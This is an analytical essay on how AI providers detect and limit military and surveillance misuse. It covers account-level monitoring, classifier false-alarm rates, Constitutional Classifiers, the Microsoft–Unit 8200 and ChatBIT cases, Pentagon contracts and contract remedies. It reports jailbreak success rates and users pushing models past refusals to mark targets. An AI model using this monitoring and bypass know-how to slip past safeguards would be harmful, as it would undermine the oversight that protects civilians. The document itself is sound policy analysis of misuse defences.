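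An account's whole history can reveal more than a single request. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone building a surveillance system, and that this person is twice as likely as an ordinary programmer to make a certain request. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to such a person from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is too low for a reviewer to act on. Ten different requests of this kind double the odds ten times, raising the chance to about 9%, which is high enough to justify a human review. This calculation overstates the chance because it treats each request as independent evidence, when anyone who builds one part of a database will probably need the others.

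Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic does something similar in practice:

1. A model summarises each exchange, including what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.
3. The report assigns a level of possible harm and cites the exchanges that support it.
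4. A person reads the more worrying reports, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, and decides what to do.

Staff compared the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had instructed it to look for. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might well have missed them.

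In its early months this method caught mostly advertising spam and little serious misuse, but account-level work has since caught more of the latter. Anthropic found the commercial vendor's platform at the pilot stage, with no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. It also traced nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing a swarm of armed drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who saw only one of those eight would have had no reason to close the account.

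As that case suggests, people can also spread a job over several accounts. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh used 29. Anthropic then has to connect the accounts before it can see the job, which takes time. The group in Yemen had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In Mali, the platform stayed in use after Anthropic closed the consultant's account. The report covers only cases that Anthropic found, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

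### A filter that is right 95% of the time

Very few requests break the rules, so even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them breach its policy. Its filter catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. It therefore flags 95 breaches and 9,999 permitted requests, so 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged requests are breaches.

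If the provider blocks everything the filter flags, about 105 harmless requests go unanswered for every breach it stops. Having people check the flagged requests instead, at three minutes each, would take about 505 hours, and five breaches would still get through. The reviewers would also spend nearly all of that time on harmless requests, so they would be likely to start approving requests out of habit.

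Lowering the rate of false alarms helps a great deal, even if the filter catches no more breaches:

| False alarms among harmless requests | Harmless requests flagged | Breaches flagged | Share of flags that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

The two lower rates come from real systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers of this type, aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless questions during a month of real traffic. It first screens every exchange with a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both the question and the answer. The first check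 can tolerate many false alarms because the system refuses a flagged request only if the second classifier agrees.

Keeping false alarms low doesn't seem to have weakened protection much. The first version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the newer version, no attack drew out answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

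These numbers are impressive, but what the classifiers do is easier than enforcing a line between analysis and action. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent looks dangerous whoever sends it. A phone call that will lead to an arrest looks like any other phone call, so a translation filter that caught 95% of such calls would probably flag far more than 1% of the rest. In September Anthropic announced new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives, which should help catch requests for rocket software. They evidently didn't cover marking targets in a photograph, since Vals AI got its requests through two months later.

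### Checking who is asking

Verifying users can reduce false alarms without improving the filter. Suppose that 8,000 of the 9,999 harmless requests flagged in the example came from scientists and security researchers whose identity and work the provider had checked. If the provider stopped filtering those users, and none of them broke the rules, only 2,094 flagged requests would remain. Only 4.5% of those would be breaches, but reviewers could check them all in about 105 hours.

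Providers already do some of this. In 2025 Anthropic allowed some users to access models whose output these classifiers don't restrict, and its later programme for life scientists follows the same idea. Anthropic also asks some users to prove their identity before using certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page reposted on Diffchecker as *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). Such a check might have helped in one of the weapons cases, where a user working on an anti-torpedo system claimed to be a US defence manufacturer but Anthropic thinks they were associated with a Chinese one.

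Verification helps honest users only if they know that a filter is affecting their requests. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Dishonest users can also learn from a notice which request to reword. Notifying users still seems worthwhile, because a scientist who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may rely on it, and the provider never hears about the mistake.

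Appeals are a weaker source of information about mistakes. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to figures repeated on a campaign page, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded in both periods. But about 95% of the banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent people who opened an account with another company instead.

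A provider could refuse to mark people or buildings as military targets in aerial images unless it has verified and approved the user, while still counting trees or finding damaged roofs for everyone. Few civilians need a list of targets, so this rule would cause fewer false alarms than one about translation. A separate classifier should enforce it, because the Vals AI results suggest that a user can persuade almost any model to comply after it refuses.

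## Enforcing the line on customers whose work the provider cannot see

A filter can only check requests that pass through it, so Anthropic's filter could not have caught the work that Mali's intelligence service gave to its own models.

Three common settings limit what providers can see of their customers' work. A cloud company generally promises not to read what its customers store. An army may use a model on a classified network, where secrecy rules restrict what the supplier's staff can see and repeat. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer again. In each setting the customer decides whether its own work counts as analysis or action, and the provider learns of a breach, if at all, from invoices, employees or journalists.

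### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli unit that uses language models to translate Palestinian phone calls, had begun storing recordings of such calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022. According to the summary of their findings in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, and the unit wanted to be able to analyse millions of calls a day. *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (Arab News, 2025) adds that the unit reportedly used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, and that the military used stored information to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them afterwards.

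A rule that restricted only action would have allowed most of this. Transcribing and translating a call are analysis, and storing a recording hardly fits any of the three tiers. The rule would first have applied when an officer chose a target, which may not have involved Microsoft's products. But Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians regardless of the task, so the storage alone could breach them.

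Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, with extra fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that they had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. The company also acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on clouds run by other companies. The finding was therefore weak evidence that no harm had occurred.

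After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Seven weeks after publication, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

The reviewers reached this result without opening the ministry's files. They examined Microsoft's own financial statements, emails, messages and other business records, and found information about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft must already have had some of those records in May. The most likely explanation for the different result is that the journalists had described a particular unit, a particular kind of data and the country where the servers were, so the reviewers knew what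 to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

A provider can learn a good deal from a storage bill alone. Ordinary telephone audio takes up about 29 megabytes an hour, so 11,500 terabytes would hold roughly 400 million hours of it. The military presumably stored other things there too, but even a tenth of that total would be 40 million hours, far more than an investigation of named suspects would need. The provider also has to consider who the customer is, because a bank that records its customer service calls might build up a large archive too. Volume and identity are much better evidence of mass surveillance than of targeting, because the ban on mass surveillance depends on scale. Neither would reveal whether the unit was using the calls to choose targets.

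The suspension probably didn't end the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting reproduced in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud next. Berger reports that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed everything up and the military had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to say so, but the unit also had seven weeks' warning, which is enough time to copy a lot of data.

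Microsoft also kept the ministry as a customer. Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, still lists translation among the services the company provides. That is consistent with its terms, since translating a letter from a foreign embassy isn't mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups asked for a wider suspension. EFF, an American digital rights group, joined another letter in May 2026 asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings, which the final report confirms only in general terms.

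The report also announces five changes:

- stricter human rights review before national security contracts
- a closer look at how the company manages employees' security clearances in some foreign markets
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and circumstances change
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously

The second change matters because an employee with a security clearance from a foreign government may know things they can't tell their own head office. None of the changes gives Microsoft the right to inspect what a customer stores.

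Resale creates another gap. In 2023 OpenAI still banned military use of its models, but the Pentagon could access them through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which was not subject to the same policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. A provider that wants its rules to apply to a reseller's customers has to put them in the reseller's contract.

### The Chinese army's version of Llama

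Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's leading research body, the Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. They further trained an early 13-billion-parameter version on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They described the resulting model, ChatBIT, as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and for supporting operational decisions. They hoped to apply it later to strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. The researchers didn't say whether the army was using it.

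ChatBIT's makers therefore planned to extend the same model from analysis towards action. They had the weights, so they didn't need Meta's permission or help. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which prohibits military and espionage uses.

The licence gave Meta few practical options. Under the terms it has used since Llama 2, Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, who must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California. A Californian start-up would take termination seriously because a court could order it to pay damages, but a military institute in Beijing could ignore it, and Meta could not check whether the institute had deleted the model. Meta could also ask a hosting site to take down an adapted model, but only if somebody had published it there.

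A licence like this mostly restrains people who want to comply or who have something to lose in court. That includes many defence contractors, whom the ban kept from harmless work too. Fortune (2024) reported that much of the Pentagon's work with generative AI was then small-scale and fairly mundane. A few days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that American government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security. The licence now allowed one army to do tasks, such as summarising an intelligence report, that it still forbade to another. This restriction depends on who the end user is, and Meta can't enforce it after the model is downloaded.

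A developer's most important decision is whether to publish a model's weights. If a model is unusually good at marking targets, the developer could keep it on its own servers, where it can close a customer's account, and publish only weaker models. This protects less once a competitor publishes a comparable model. Chinese developers now release strong models, such as Kimi K3, so a Chinese army laboratory has little need for an old version of Llama.

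### What the Pentagon signed in 2025

On a classified network, the provider at least has a named customer with a signed contract and a budget. On 14 July 2025, CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The terms were not public until September 2026, when The Intercept published more than 400 pages of heavily redacted records it had obtained through a lawsuit.

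Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, so the work covered all three tiers from the beginning. All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to share information with each other.

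The companies were also supposed to forecast the risks of their own future models, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead. Her objection is fair, although independent assessors would still need the companies' help to learn what their future models can do.

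The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract that defines "mission models" as ones designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". That definition may never have taken effect, because OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the executed contract doesn't include it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, but neither side has released the full final text.

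Refusal rates matter more on a classified network than elsewhere because the provider cannot read the prompts. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them there, but the provider loses this safeguard if a customer can have the training removed.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend these deals to its classified networks and to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but had accepted many others. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon was already using Claude for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

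Anthropic allowed operational planning, which is already close to action, but refused mass surveillance, which is mostly analysis, so the dispute was not about where analysis ends and action begins. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that existing law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant. The reliability argument might stop applying as models improve, but better models would make the gap in the law worse because they can combine scattered records into a profile of almost anyone.

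The talks broke down in late February. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February. The campaign against Iran began the next day, reportedly with Claude still built into Maven, so the government had not yet been able to replace it.

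Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and did not think the company's products were a meaningful threat to national security.

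On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems. It also supports restrictions on contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

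Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal grounds. The appeals ruling is more troubling for a provider that wants to enforce a policy on work it can't see, because such a provider depends on the model's own refusals, and the majority treated the supplier's control over the model's behavior as a reason for fear. A company could reduce that fear by writing the refusals into the contract and promising not to change them without notice. That might not have helped Anthropic, since the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves.

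### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines for its work with the Defense Department: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it quotes is looser. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, this clause doesn't prohibit the use.

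The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a person's approval under the same authorities. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank 40 buildings for attack, and a commander reads the list for a minute and approves it. The model has not directed a weapon or made the final decision, so the quoted language seems to allow this use.

OpenAI adds that the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law wouldn't loosen them. The quoted text gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons (January 2023), but elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" without a date, which a government lawyer could read as the law at the time of use.

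After public criticism, OpenAI added wording on 2 March that bans deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This closes much of the gap that Amodei had identified. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a separate agreement. But The Intercept (2026) pointed out that month that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. In the records released in September, the government had blacked out the whole section on mission models.

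OpenAI backs up the wording by running the model in the cloud, keeping control of its safeguards, and involving engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work. It says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses the red lines, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself. The last claim is right about steering a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing about choosing targets, because a cloud model's labels could still be used to train a smaller system for the drone, the danger Vals AI raised.

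Google's agreement for classified work reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions. xAI, now part of SpaceX, reportedly accepted an all-lawful-uses standard too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network deals that left out Anthropic, as DW reported. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and quotes the Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use". The article only presumes that the others accepted the same terms as OpenAI. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), one contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

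A company without a veto can still object, or end the contract if the customer breaks the terms, but only if it finds out. Hundreds of Google employees warned their chief executive in a letter that harmful use could happen without their knowledge because the work is classified, the Miami Herald reported.

### Who should classify a use?

Suppose a military office buys the location records of 50,000 phones that were near a protest. It asks a model to work out who attended, and says it is looking for one foreign agent. The office's lawyers might call this foreign intelligence analysis, while the supplier might call it mass domestic surveillance. Both descriptions fit the same query, so somebody needs the authority to decide which one applies.

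The government bases its claim to that authority on accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut a budget, and a court can stop an unlawful programme, but the public can't vote out a software company's policy team. The government also has a practical argument, because Maven combines the products of several suppliers. If each defined targeting differently, an officer might have to consult several policies before planning one strike. Even some critics of military AI dislike leaving these decisions to companies. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

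Suppliers can answer that a company may choose what to sell. When Microsoft cut off services to Unit 8200, Smith wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a model fails, and a legal use can still depend on software that isn't good enough for it.

Berger also argues that a supplier can act as an outside check, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and an intelligence agency under pressure after a failure may not restrain itself. But he warns that governments that fear a sudden cut-off will avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. He also finds it unclear where a company's objections should stop, such as whether Microsoft, if it won't store intercepted calls, should also object when the same unit lists suspects in Excel.

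Accountability is a good reason for the government to decide what the law allows. It is a weaker reason for making a particular company supply everything the law allows, because the government can usually buy from someone else, as it did from OpenAI. It is weaker still when the use is secret, because voters can't judge a use they don't know about. The Brennan Center points out that Congress and the public often can't see whether military AI follows the laws of war, and that the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor proprietary systems.

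A supplier therefore has a good claim to refuse some lawful uses if it names them before signing. It has a much weaker claim to reinterpret a vague term during an operation. Words such as "analysis" and "targeting" easily lead to disputes of that kind, and attaching two lists of examples to the contract would prevent more of them than either word. For the protest, the parties could agree in advance that identifying more than a set number of Americans from bought data counts as surveillance, no matter whom the office is looking for.

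### What the law of armed conflict may ask of companies

The law of armed conflict mainly binds warring states and armed groups, but it also matters to private people whose work is closely linked to the fighting. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, considers when companies may become lawful targets and when they may be accountable for violations. Companies already face the danger of attack. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that provided a wide range of civilian services.

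A building is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software might qualify. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including patients whose hospital keeps its records on the same servers.

Civilian employees are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation. It must be likely to cause harm of a certain seriousness, be meant to support one side against another, and cause the harm directly, either in one step or as an integral part of a coordinated operation. Designing a weapon in a factory is normally too remote from the harm, but analysing tactical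 intelligence and passing it to the attacking forces is direct enough.

Under the guidance, a civilian's protection depends on how closely their work is tied to a particular attack, and analysis gets no special treatment. A civilian who interprets drone images for a unit about to fire may lose protection without touching a weapon, while a colleague who wrote the software a year earlier usually keeps it. A provider could apply the same test in a contract, allowing general translation but setting conditions on any output for an attack already being planned.

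Criminal liability depends partly on what people knew. The International Criminal Court can try an executive but not a company, and under its statute a person who assists a crime is liable only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it. Some other courts have accepted that knowing the help would contribute to the crime is enough. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer knowing less about a military customer. But deliberate ignorance is a poor defence, and after the August 2025 reports Microsoft could hardly have claimed not to know about the allegations. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which are not legally binding but which Microsoft says it follows, companies should also look for harm linked to their customers.

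### Comparing the remedies

A provider that can't see a customer's work can still negotiate for information and for a way to stop. It has five remedies, which work very differently in the three settings.

| Remedy | Customer's cloud storage | Classified network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Useful if the auditor may look at content | Need auditors with clearances, who may not be free to publish | No practical way in |
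| Logs | Show volume and services used, but rarely purpose | Can record requests if the provider runs the model | The user keeps or deletes them |
| Provider's engineers on site | Uncommon in ordinary sales | Can see how staff use the outputs, but must keep secrets | Only if the user asks for help |
| Notice of new uses | Depends on the customer's honesty | Depends on honesty, but a named official can be made responsible | Hard to enforce |
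| Suspension | Quick, though the customer may have copied the data | Possible, but may endanger an operation or bring retaliation | Can't switch off a copy |

Logs are probably the easiest place to start. Suppose an intelligence unit tells its provider that it expects to translate 10,000 calls a month, and the logs show three million. The provider can tell that the unit's description was wrong or is out of date without reading any transcripts. A notice clause would have obliged the unit to report the change, and the logs let the provider catch it if the unit doesn't. In its second review, Microsoft also used consumption records, but it started from a published allegation.

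An audit can show whether a customer has kept to the agreed uses when usage volume does not. Microsoft's promise not to open customers' files protects hospitals and newspapers as well as armies, so giving providers a general right to inspect files would do more harm than good. Instead, an independent auditor with a security clearance could examine a sample and tell the provider only whether the customer had complied. The customer would have to consent before the sale. A powerful customer may refuse, and the provider could reasonably respond by selling it less.

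Engineers on site learn things that logs don't record, such as whether officers read a ranking or just approve it. But they work beside the customer every day and may come to share its aims. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military technology at Cambridge, told Biddle that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. An engineer who adjusts a target list during an operation may also be taking a direct part in hostilities. A provider that wants observers should choose people who don't also tune the system and have them report to someone outside the sales team.

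Monitoring is of little use to a provider that has no right to act on what it sees. An engineer at OpenAI might see the officer's ranking of 40 buildings and the commander's one-minute approval and still have no grounds to object, because the quoted contract terms allow both. The provider therefore has to negotiate the prohibited uses before it negotiates monitoring.

Suspension is the only remedy here that directly stops the provider's contribution, and the other remedies depend on the threat of it. It is also what a military customer fears most, since losing a system during an operation could get people killed. Microsoft told the ministry about its decision and gave it a chance to show that its use had been legitimate. A contract could set out a similar procedure in advance, in which the provider complains in writing, the customer has a few days to answer, and the provider suspends the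 disputed function before the whole service. The delay would let a dishonest customer copy its data, as Unit 8200 apparently did. That risk may be acceptable for ordinary storage, but a provider that finds its model choosing targets in violation of the terms should be able to switch that function off the same day.
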